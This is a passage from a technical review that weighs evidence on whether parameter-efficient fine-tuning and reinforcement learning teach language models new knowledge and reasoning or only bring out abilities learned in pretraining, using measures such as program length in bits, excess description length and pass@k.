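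The second test used a 300-page German history book published in 2024 and 102 questions with four options each. Llama 2 scored 27.4% before adaptation, 29.4% with LoRA, 30.4% with full fine-tuning and 39.2% with MiCA. Rüdiger and Raschka describe MiCA's improvement in knowledge acquisition as up to 5.9 times LoRA's. The model answered twelve more questions correctly after MiCA than before adaptation, and two more after LoRA. With only 102 questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. MiCA scored the same in all four training runs, but repeating the training does not remove this uncertainty.

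LoRA's tiny gain on the history book also seems to conflict with its large gains on documents in Rakotonirina and colleagues' study. One likely reason is the training material. Back and colleagues trained LoRA updates on recent research papers and had a language model grade the answers. An 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 3.19 after training on the original text and 5.89 after training on questions and answers about it. Rüdiger and Raschka trained on the book's text, and by default they adapted only the query and value matrices, which store information poorly. Full fine-tuning did hardly better than LoRA on the book, so LoRA's low rank is not a convincing explanation for the tiny gain.

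### Do small updates only activate existing capabilities?

A lightweight transformation added to a pretrained model can itself contain new information, such as the entries in a phone book. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *High-Rank Structured Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, write the adapted model as the original model followed by such a transformation, but still conclude that tuning mainly strengthens or weakens what is already there. They also state that an earlier paper "demonstrates" that parameter-efficient tuning "primarily activates existing capabilities" rather than introducing new knowledge.

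*Look Within or Look Beyond?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the paper they cite, has the same first author. It makes a weaker claim, that a pattern in the trained values "suggests" these methods mostly adapt a model to follow instruction formats. In a 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2 model trained on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers, the changes made by LoRA and prefixes clustered more closely around zero than those made by full fine-tuning.

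The size of individual weight changes is a poor measure of what a model has learned. If 4,096 weights feeding one output each change by only 0.01, and every input is 1 or −1 with a sign that matches the change, the output moves by about 41. A small change can also carry new information, as a short message can. Learning to follow instructions may require little new knowledge, so even a method that could teach a model a great deal might mostly bring out existing abilities when used with Alpaca, an instruction-following dataset.

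Liu and colleagues also give two mathematical arguments. They prove that the models LoRA and similar methods can reach are a strict subset of those that full fine-tuning can reach, but such a subset can still include models with new abilities. They also derive a limit on how far an update can change the output:

$$\|f(x) - f_0(x)\| \le \sum_{k=1}^{N} (ML)^{N-k}\, L\,\|\Phi_k\|\,\|x\|$$

In this formula, $f_0$ is the original model, $f$ is the adapted one, $N$ is the number of layers, and $M$ and $L$ limit how much each layer can magnify its input. The paper interprets the formula as a limit set by the number of trained values, but the only property of the update that appears in it is its size in each layer, $\|\Phi_k\|$. Even a rank-1 update, which has few trained values, can have any size.

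LoRA did fall short on some tasks in their comparisons. On grade-school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2 scored 14.0% before training, 22.9% with rank-8 LoRA and 30.0% with full fine-tuning. The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning was 11 points for the 13-billion-weight model but only 1 point for the 70-billion-weight model. This is evidence that a particular small update can be too weak for a task, but it does not show that LoRA's gains came only from existing abilities.

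The studies of random sequences, false statements and new documents contradict the claim that small updates can only bring out existing abilities. The claim is more plausible as a description of common uses, such as training a model to follow instructions. What an update stores also depends on the training signal. Tan and colleagues planted secrets in the answers of some training examples. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning with the same adapter stored none, because the model rarely or never produced the secrets on its own.

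Showing that a small update has taught a large model a new skill is harder than showing that it has taught the model new facts. In the tests on documents, the model could already read, compare dates and do arithmetic, so the update mainly had to supply the content. Back and colleagues found that, after the same training, Qwen3 models with 14 billion weights did better than those with 0.6 billion, although the gains between 1.7 and 8 billion were small. Part of the adapted models' performance therefore depended on abilities the update had not supplied.

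## Measuring in bits what adaptation adds

Researchers debating the superficial alignment hypothesis first tried to judge how much adaptation adds by counting training examples. Two groups have since proposed ways to measure this in bits.

### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining". On this view, alignment, the later training that turns the model into an assistant, only teaches it which formats to use with people, so a small set of examples should be enough. To test this, they trained a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and answers in the style of a helpful assistant. Three quarters of these came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow.

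Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. The workers also tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

This is good evidence that a model needs few examples to start acting as an assistant. It is weaker evidence about skills such as mathematics, because the crowd workers only chose the answer they preferred.

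### Gains from more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, turned to tasks with answers that a program can check. They trained base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following, or questions that require combining several facts. The score $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

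$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 10, ten times as many examples would multiply a model's score by about 1.26, for instance from 40% to 50%. Another increase by the same factor would require ten times as many examples again.

They also trained one copy of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained copy solved 14.7% of new GSM8K problems, and the GSM8K-trained copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the answers using LIMA's own comparison prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K-trained copy's 0.24% of the time. A judge can therefore prefer the model that is correct less often, which weakens the original evidence for the hypothesis in mathematics.

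To find out what the additional examples improved, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the errors of models trained on different amounts of data. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. Total mistakes in mathematics also correlated more closely with reasoning errors ($r^2 = 0.98$) than with formatting errors ($r^2 = 0.93$). That difference is not very informative, because each correlation covers only four versions of one model and a wrong answer to a mathematics problem nearly always contains a reasoning error.

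One of their results even looks like elicitation. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after the Llama 3 model's training data ended. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After training on questions that combine several facts, none from after the cutoff, it answered 32% correctly. Since this training did not include the new facts, it must have made the model better at using what it already knew, or at guessing. In a later summary of the research, Raghavendra wrote that a little fine-tuning gives a base model the style of multi-step reasoning, and that further fine-tuning helps, but the gains are marginal for the cost of the data.

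Nathan Lambert, who helped train the OLMoE models, calls the hypothesis wrong in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025), mainly because he rejects the idea that post-training (everything after most of pretraining) changes only style. He still thinks it mostly extracts and amplifies useful behaviour from the base model. His team raised OLMoE's average score from 35 to 48 without changing most of the pretraining. Lambert admits that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and considers it safer to assume that the model was exposed to it in pretraining. This assumption favours elicitation but isn't evidence for it. His definition of post-training also includes high-quality web text used late in pretraining, which could supply new content.

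A model that improves steadily with more data could be getting better at applying a skill it already has, or it could be acquiring the skill piece by piece. Counting examples cannot distinguish the two, because some examples can provide far more information than others.

### The shortest program for a task

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the number of examples with the length of a program. They define a task $T$ by its possible inputs, how often each occurs, and a rule for scoring answers. A program's score is its average over those inputs, so listing the answers to a few questions does not help much. The complexity of the task at score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches that score:

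$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

Adding two numbers has a low complexity, because one line of code does it. Solving 90% of grade-school word problems presumably has a very high complexity, because the program would have to interpret English, plan the steps and carry them out. The conditional complexity $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can also use a model with weights $\theta$, not counting the weights themselves. The difference between a task's unconditional and conditional complexity is the information that the model contains about the task.

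A model is $(b, \delta)$-adaptable to a task if

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \le b$$

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex without a model, but a pretrained model can be adapted to them with a small $b$ and a high $\delta$. The restriction to complex tasks rules out cases like addition. We learn nothing about a model from a short program that lets it add numbers, because a program of similar length could add them without the model.

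Nobody can compute these minimum lengths in general. But any program that reaches a score gives an upper limit on the complexity at that score, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs of three kinds:

- **Training data.** The program contains compressed examples. It unpacks a batch, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to unpack the next batch.
- **Adapters.** The program contains the trained values of a LoRA update, usually at 16 bits each.
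- **Prompts.** The program contains compressed text, which it unpacks and places before each question.

The model does the compression. A token to which the model gives a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and a token with a probability close to 1 takes almost none. The same examples therefore take fewer bits with a model that already predicts them well. The length also includes the code that runs everything, but not standard Python libraries or the work of finding the program. A prompt found after a long search is as short as the same prompt written at the first attempt.

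Measuring in bits puts all the methods on one scale. The rank-8 LoRA update described earlier has 4.2 million values, which take about 67 million bits to store at 16 bits each. This is an upper limit on what the update adds, and probably a loose one, since Tan and colleagues found that adapters hold far fewer than 16 bits per trained number.

### How short the programs were

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and two Olmo3 models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion weights. For the main results, they used checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining. The tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which checks whether answers follow simple rules such as "use only lowercase".

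Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. If that program worked by putting examples in a prompt, the script for doing so took up 3,704 bits and the compressed text only about 650. On translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-weight model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU.

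Half a kilobyte cannot hold a method for understanding and solving word problems, so most of what the model used must have been in its weights. Raising the largest model's score about six more points, to 78.4%, took a program of 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, which is roughly 275 times as long. Longer programs did not improve much on that. On IFEval, the models needed slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores.

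Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, and training data did among medium-length ones. The longest programs on the curve contained adapters.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues can use these curves to answer critics such as Raghavendra and colleagues, who took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model close to its best score, and found that they do not. A short program can take a model most of the way to that score, even though the last few points require a long one. If the hypothesis includes a target score, it can therefore hold at moderate scores, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues have to concede that it may fail at high ones.

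They give a similar reply to a 2025 study by Chen, Perin and colleagues, which counted knowledge as superficial if a model could show it after training on only its final output layer. By that test, mathematical reasoning was not superficial. But training that layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate, so a model's failure on the test does not show that the task needs much added information. The model may already have had the ability in a form that changing the last layer could not bring out.

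### Before and after post-training

Comparing checkpoints from different stages of training shows when a high score becomes possible and when reaching it takes only a few bits. The best result for the 7-billion-weight Olmo3 on GSM8K was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. On IFEval, the scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. The random network presumably scores that high on IFEval because it can satisfy a rule such as "do not use commas" by accident.

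The pretrained models needed long programs to reach their best scores. The 7-billion-weight Olmo3 needed about 5 million bits for GSM8K and 25 million for IFEval. SmolLM3 kept improving on GSM8K up to 50 billion bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, extending the programs beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference to either model, and SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K was 82.8%, up from 58.4%.

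The 6.2-gigabyte figure probably far overstates the complexity. It is about the size of SmolLM3's three billion weights at 16 bits each, which suggests that the program contained a full retrained copy of the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the size of their GSM8K training data at about 30 million bits, or roughly 4 megabytes. A program that contained this data and repeated the training should produce the same weights, and it would be more than a thousand times shorter.

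They use the same reasoning against a 2024 study that compressed the changes made by fine-tuning to about one bit per weight. For SmolLM3, that would still be 3 billion bits, about 100 times the size of the data. The changes cannot contain more information than the data and training procedure that together determine them.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret the fall in complexity after post-training as a measure of how much post-training brings out what the model learned earlier. But complexity could also fall if post-training taught the model a new skill, because the skill would then be stored in the weights and a short program could bring it out. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion distinct tokens, about 150 gigabytes of text, which is enough data to teach new skills. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that both models' post-training data also included training data for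 GSM8K and IFEval, so they ran two further tasks to separate out the effect of that data.

### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues measure the information a model absorbs in training, rather than the length of a finished program. They imagine that Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have an identical one. Both have the same pretrained model, training procedure and questions, but only Alice has the answers, called labels.

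Alice can send Bob the labels in far fewer bits than the trained weights. For each question, she encodes the label using the current model's predictions, so a label with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. Bob decodes it, and they both train on it before the next question. At the end, Bob has the same model as Alice. The total number of bits she sends is the sum of the model's losses on each example just before training on it.

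Some of those bits have not taught the model anything lasting. If the final model still cannot fully predict new labels, then part of each message was unpredictable detail. Excess description length, or EDL, subtracts this part:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the loss on example $i$ before the model trains on it, $n$ is the number of examples, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the trained model's average loss on new examples.

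Suppose a model trains on 1,000 yes/no labels. At first its predictions are no better than chance, so each label takes 1 bit to send. Five examples are enough to identify the task, and the loss then falls to 0.1 bit and stays there. Alice sends 5 × 1 + 995 × 0.1 = 104.5 bits. Sending 1,000 new labels with the final model would take 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 bits, so the EDL is the difference, 4.5 bits. If the loss instead falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.1 bit over the whole set, it averages 0.55 bits per label, so Alice sends about 550 bits and the EDL is about 450. Both models end with the same loss, but the second absorbed about 100 times as much information.

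The number of examples also matters, as the table shows for runs that stop early. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the loss on new labels equals the loss when training stops.

| Examples | EDL, sudden fall | EDL per example, sudden fall | EDL, gradual fall | EDL per example, gradual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 bits | 0.45 | 0.05 bits | 0.005 |
| 100 | 4.5 bits | 0.045 | 4.5 bits | 0.045 |
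| 1,000 | 4.5 bits | 0.0045 | 450 bits | 0.45 |

At 100 examples the two EDLs are equal, although the first model's loss has fallen to 0.1 bit and the second's is still 0.91. So a low EDL is a sign of elicitation only if performance has improved a lot. The trend in EDL per example as the dataset grows is more informative. EDL per example shrinks when the loss falls suddenly, because further examples add nothing, and rises when the loss falls gradually. Donoway and colleagues propose the shrinking trend as a signature of elicitation and the rising trend as a signature of teaching.

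EDL is closely related to the program lengths above. A program that contains compressed training data is much like Alice's message, except that it must include the questions as well as the labels. The program's length also counts the unpredictable details that EDL subtracts.

### Random labels, many concepts and answer formats

Donoway and colleagues use simplified models of learning to explain what affects EDL. If the yes/no labels are random, each one takes 1 bit to send, and the final model still needs 1 bit for each new label, so the EDL is zero even if the model has memorised the whole training set. EDL therefore differs from the storage that Tan and colleagues measured, since storing random sequences in an adapter doesn't help it predict new ones. EDL can even be negative. If memorising the labels makes the model overconfident and raises its loss to 1.2 bits per new label, the EDL for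 1,000 labels is −200 bits.

Another model explains why EDL per example might rise during teaching. Suppose a task involves $K$ separate concepts, each example illustrates one of them at random, and the model has to see a concept once to learn it. An unknown concept costs $\Delta$ more bits than a known one. After $n$ examples, about $K(1 - e^{-n/K})$ concepts have turned up, each of which cost $\Delta$ extra bits the first time. The share of concepts still missing is $e^{-n/K}$, and it raises the loss on new examples. Subtracting that loss gives

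$$\mathrm{EDL} \approx \Delta\left[K(1 - e^{-n/K}) - n\,e^{-n/K}\right]$$

With 100 concepts and $\Delta = 1$, EDL per example is about 0.05 bits after 10 examples, 0.30 after 179 and 0.10 after 1,000. The early examples contribute little because what the model learns from them applies to only a few test questions. EDL per example peaks when the model has seen most of the concepts, then falls because later examples repeat what it knows.

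Learning an answer format can by itself look like elicitation. Suppose the first answer contains 10 bits of unfamiliar formatting, which the model learns at once, while each yes/no label stays at 1 bit. The total EDL is 10 bits after one example and still 10 bits after 100, so the EDL per example falls from 10 bits to 0.1. This drop looks like elicitation, but the model is still guessing every answer. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

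Their formal result implies that a yes/no label adds at most 1 bit to the EDL, even in the earlier case where one example fits only one of 1,024 familiar rules. But the result assumes that the rules divide evenly between the two answers, in which case 512 rules would still fit after the example. If only one of the 1,024 equally likely rules predicts the label, an ideal learner gives that label a probability of 1/1,024, and sending it takes 10 bits. A single label can provide 10 bits of information only when the learner gives it a probability this low.

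### Experiments with EDL

According to Donoway and colleagues, experiments with Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models confirm the two signatures. In the most convincing test, the researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operators, so they knew it had the skill when they measured EDL on a related task. This prior training changed the task's signature from that of teaching to that of elicitation, and reduced the amount of information involved by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Shuffling the labels brought the EDL close to zero, as the theory predicts.

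*Bits That Count* (2026) reports the same contrast for arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. A few bits in a single example were often enough to reach a large share of a model's maximum score. The paper also uses EDL to predict when LoRA and similar methods will do worse than full fine-tuning.

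Donoway and colleagues roughly estimate that small adapters begin to fall behind at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained number in elicitation, and at more than 1 bit in teaching. For the rank-8 LoRA update with 4.2 million trained numbers, that would be 42,000 to 420,000 bits for elicitation and more than 4.2 million for teaching. The teaching threshold resembles the storage limits that Tan and colleagues measured, but the elicitation threshold is harder to explain, because an adapter that holds so little information should have plenty of capacity left. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for the thresholds is an open question.

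### Training ten random weights

If eliciting an ability takes few bits, changing a handful of weights should be enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) tests this by training a few randomly chosen parameters and freezing the rest. The measure is the share of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one that this recovers:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s - s_0}{s_{\text{full}} - s_0}$$

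If a pretrained model scores 20% and full fine-tuning brings it to 60%, a score of 40% recovers half of the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. The result held across several task formats, model families and sizes, and for reasoning models.

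Choosing the parameters at random strengthens the evidence because their positions then contain no information about the task, so only their trained values can. At 16 bits each, ten values hold 160 bits, about half as much as a 20-token instruction, and a hundred values hold 1,600 bits. That is enough to point a model to a skill or to the right format for an answer, but too little to contain the skill itself.

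However, "up to 50%" describes the most favourable cases, and some of the recovered gap may come from learning the format. Raghavendra and colleagues found that models pick up format from about 100 examples. Recovering the rest of the gap takes many more parameters, and ten thousand values at 16 bits hold 160,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes, enough for a fair number of new facts. The measure also depends on what full fine-tuning achieves. If full training on the same data added little that was new, recovering 95% of its gain doesn't show whether so few parameters could teach a model something harder.

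### Upper limits and training choices

Both measures depend on the method used to find a small adaptation, so neither gives a fixed property of a model. The shortest program anyone has found for a task may be far longer than the shortest one that exists, so a long program is weak evidence of teaching, as the 6.2-gigabyte case illustrates. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by combining training data with a few trained values, but did not succeed. They do not know whether this failed because their curves are already close to the true limit or because the method was poor. The random-parameter experiments likewise give only upper limits on how many parameters a given score requires.

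A short program is stronger evidence that the model contributed most of the ability, but only if the task is complex without the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not measure this complexity, because they would have had to find the shortest program that solves the task without any model. That program is probably long for grade-school word problems, but it may be short for a narrow task that follows a simple rule. Program length also ignores running time. A program of very few bits could teach a model to multiply by generating millions of multiplication problems, working out the answers with ordinary arithmetic and training the model on them.

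EDL depends on the training procedure. Donoway and colleagues consider this desirable, since some procedures extract information from data more efficiently than others, but the dependence makes a single value hard to interpret. If a lower learning rate meant that the model in the first example needed 50 labels instead of five, the EDL would be 45 bits instead of 4.5, with the same model, data and final loss. Training in batches has a similar effect, because the model is scored on a whole batch before it trains on any of it. With batches of 32, the EDL could not be lower than 28.8 bits, even if five labels were enough. Comparisons therefore make sense only when researchers keep the training procedure the same or vary it deliberately.

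Neither measure gives a clear boundary between elicitation and teaching. Vergara-Browne and colleagues find no principled way to decide whether a 1,000-bit program that reaches 90% accuracy is superficial, so they report the whole curve. EDL also shares the weakness of any test based on how little information an adaptation needs, since learning the missing catalogue number would still take very few bits. The trend in EDL per example comes closer to a natural boundary because it requires no threshold in bits. But a task that calls for a familiar skill, a new format and a few unknown facts will mix the two trends, and the result will depend on which tokens the researchers score and which dataset sizes they try.

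Donoway and colleagues also restrict their analysis to supervised fine-tuning, where Alice has labels to send. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it generates itself, and they leave extending EDL to this kind of training for later work.

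## Training for reasoning as a test case

AI companies have used reinforcement learning to make language models much better at mathematics and programming, with OpenAI's o1 (2024) an early large-scale example. For each problem, the model writes several answers, including its reasoning. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. Training makes the answers that passed more probable and those that failed less probable. This training includes no worked solutions, which raises the question of whether it adds any reasoning ability or only makes the model use what it has more reliably.

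A common version of the method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward $r_i$, which is 1 or 0, with the mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$ of the rewards in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers an answer's probability. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the rewards provide no signal. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight will contain a correct answer. The model can still get better at such a problem by practising on others, because it uses the same weights for all of them.

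### One try or hundreds

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this training using pass@k, the probability of at least one correct answer in $k$ tries. For mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion on six benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K's grade-school problems to the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students. They sampled up to 128 answers per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and up to 1,024 on AIME and AMC, an easier competition.

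The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and usually overtook them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version with 128 tries. Yue and colleagues found similar patterns in programming and in problems with images, although those experiments started from models that already had instruction training.

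The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's scores changed as it trained on 2,000 competition problems, both on those problems and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, one try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, one try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
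| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became far more reliable, but it solved no more problems in 256 tries than before training. The evidence that training reduces what a model can solve is weaker, because the loss is small and models trained with three of the six algorithms tested scored slightly above the base model on the new problems with 256 tries.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model already contains all the reasoning paths of the trained model. The lists of problems each model solved are good evidence for this. The 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a list of solved programming problems, the trained model solved only one that the base model did not.

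They also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's answers to two AIME problems. The average probability per token was similar to that of the answers the base model was most likely to write itself. But one very unlikely token barely changes this average, even if the answer depends on it. A token that the base model would choose only once in a million tries raises the perplexity (the inverse of the average probability) of a 1,000-token answer by only about 1.4%.

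Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, had a different effect. A Qwen2.5-Math model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, did better than its base model no matter how many tries the two models were given. This fits the idea that new abilities have to come from outside the model, since the solutions contain methods as well as answers.

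### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

A checker that looks only at the final answer can reward a lucky guess. This matters especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a correct answer as a success only if the reasoning was also correct. They compared the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had another model judge each solution several times. The base model caught up when only the final answer counted, but when the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024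 tries. The gap was less apparent on MATH500 and AMC, which the base model could solve with correct reasoning within a few tries, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read all the correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. For the hardest AIME problems, they found one for five of the base model's six and four of the trained model's six. The same pattern in programming is also hard to attribute to luck, because code rarely passes a full set of tests by accident.

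But their own judgement of soundness may have been generous. They print two AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning by the base model, and one contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The difference between the totals is still the correct 1,119, which leads the model to the right answer, 73. The solution is not a pure guess, because its final equation was correct, but not all of its reasoning is sound.

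The results of Wen and colleagues depend on an AI judge with 8 billion weights, whose verdicts they checked by hand only on some of the hardest problems. The judge was trained on the output of a reasoning model, so it may favour the style of solution that reinforcement learning produces. Their main comparison also used only one pair of models.

Their measurements, even if right, don't show that training created the reasoning. Wen and colleagues prove that rewarding correct answers also favours sound reasoning, if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning. Suppose 10% of a model's solutions are sound, and that sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time and faulty ones 10%. Half of the rewarded solutions are then sound, so training makes sound reasoning more common. This explanation assumes that the model already reasons soundly sometimes, so it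 is compatible with elicitation.

### Longer training and outside help

Another reply is that the experiments stopped too soon. According to Wen and colleagues, the 2025 paper *ProRL* suggested that earlier studies had trained models in only one field and stopped before real exploration could begin. It reported new reasoning patterns after longer training, but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Wen and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of AceReason-Nemotron that found a significant improvement even with 1,024 tries, including a lasting lead on a programming benchmark.

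These results contradict a general rule that reinforcement learning cannot extend the range of problems a model can solve, but they are consistent with Yue and colleagues' measurements, in which longer training on one kind of problem lowered the model's score when it had 256 tries at each problem. Most studies in this debate use models with at most 32 billion weights because the training is expensive. Yue and colleagues leave open whether training on a larger scale could eventually enable a model to solve problems that its base model cannot.

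Cai and colleagues tried to give the model a training signal on problems it could not solve. They sampled 256 answers to each problem to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, then had a teacher model write solutions to 20 of them. They trained the model on these solutions, continued with reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole process three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, this raised the average score with 256 tries by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

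Rewards alone cannot explain the improvement, because the teacher supplied about 60 solutions. If each were 2,000 tokens long and carried one bit per token, they would contain 120,000 bits, enough to describe several new techniques. They could also have prompted the model to use techniques it knew but had not tried. The experiment is good evidence that a little outside help could produce gains that ordinary reinforcement learning did not, but it does not show whether the solutions taught the model new abilities or elicited existing ones.

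### Borrowing a few words

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities, a much smaller intervention on the base model should produce part of the gain. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning had raised the success rate of a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 base model from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model nearly always began its answers with "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues started the base model's answers with that word and let it write the rest, its success rate rose to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

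The word contains no mathematics, so this part of the gain is a clear case of elicitation. Zhang and colleagues cite another 2026 study that found that a short opening of this kind, taken from the training data, recovers much of the gain. The word may work because the model has learned to associate it with careful solutions.

They then let the base model write the answer, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised the success rate to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. When they instead used the base model's own most probable token at those positions, the success rate reached only 14.7%. The trained model's choices therefore helped by more than making sampling less random.

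This shows that the trained model differs from its base at relatively few points, but those differences could still contain a lot of information. The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model supplied about 250 tokens in each, based on the problem and all the preceding text. Similarly, a good mathematician could teach a student a great deal by correcting one word in twenty-five.

### Changing only the sampling

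Sampling methods avoid this difficulty because they add no knowledge from a trained model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, left the base model and its prompt unchanged and drew answers from a different distribution, which favours whole answers $y$ that the base model finds probable:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)^\alpha$$

*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains how this differs from the usual way of making a model less random, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose an answer can begin with A, with probability 0.6, or with B, with probability 0.4. A has six equally likely continuations and B has only one, so each complete answer that begins with A has probability 0.1, while the one that begins with B has probability 0.4. With $\alpha = 4$, sharpening the first token alone raises A's probability to about 84%, whereas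 sharpening whole answers raises B's to about 98%.

No practical method can compute this distribution exactly, because there are too many possible answers. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting part of a draft and using the base model's probabilities to decide whether to keep the change. They report single-answer success rates that match, and sometimes exceed, those of a leading reinforcement learning method. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes another way to sample from the same distribution. This method is 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

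Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from Karan and Du's method. On MATH500, it raised the success rate of three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points, but versions of those models trained by reinforcement learning were about 10 points ahead. On AIME, the method brought no consistent gain over ordinary sampling. It also more often produced answers that repeated themselves or never reached a conclusion. It might have done better with a limit longer than 8,192 tokens.

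Sampling alone adds no examples or rewards, so any improvement it produces must come from the base model. These gains are strong evidence of elicitation, but they may account for only part of what reinforcement learning achieves, especially on hard problems. The failure on AIME does not show that reinforcement learning taught the rest, because a model's most probable answer may not be the best one it can produce.

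### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how few numbers are enough to improve a model's reasoning, in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Ordinary LoRA needs millions of trained numbers for a large model even at rank 1. Their variant, TinyLoRA, splits each weight matrix into its main directions and trains only a few numbers $v_i$ that control how to recombine them:

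$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

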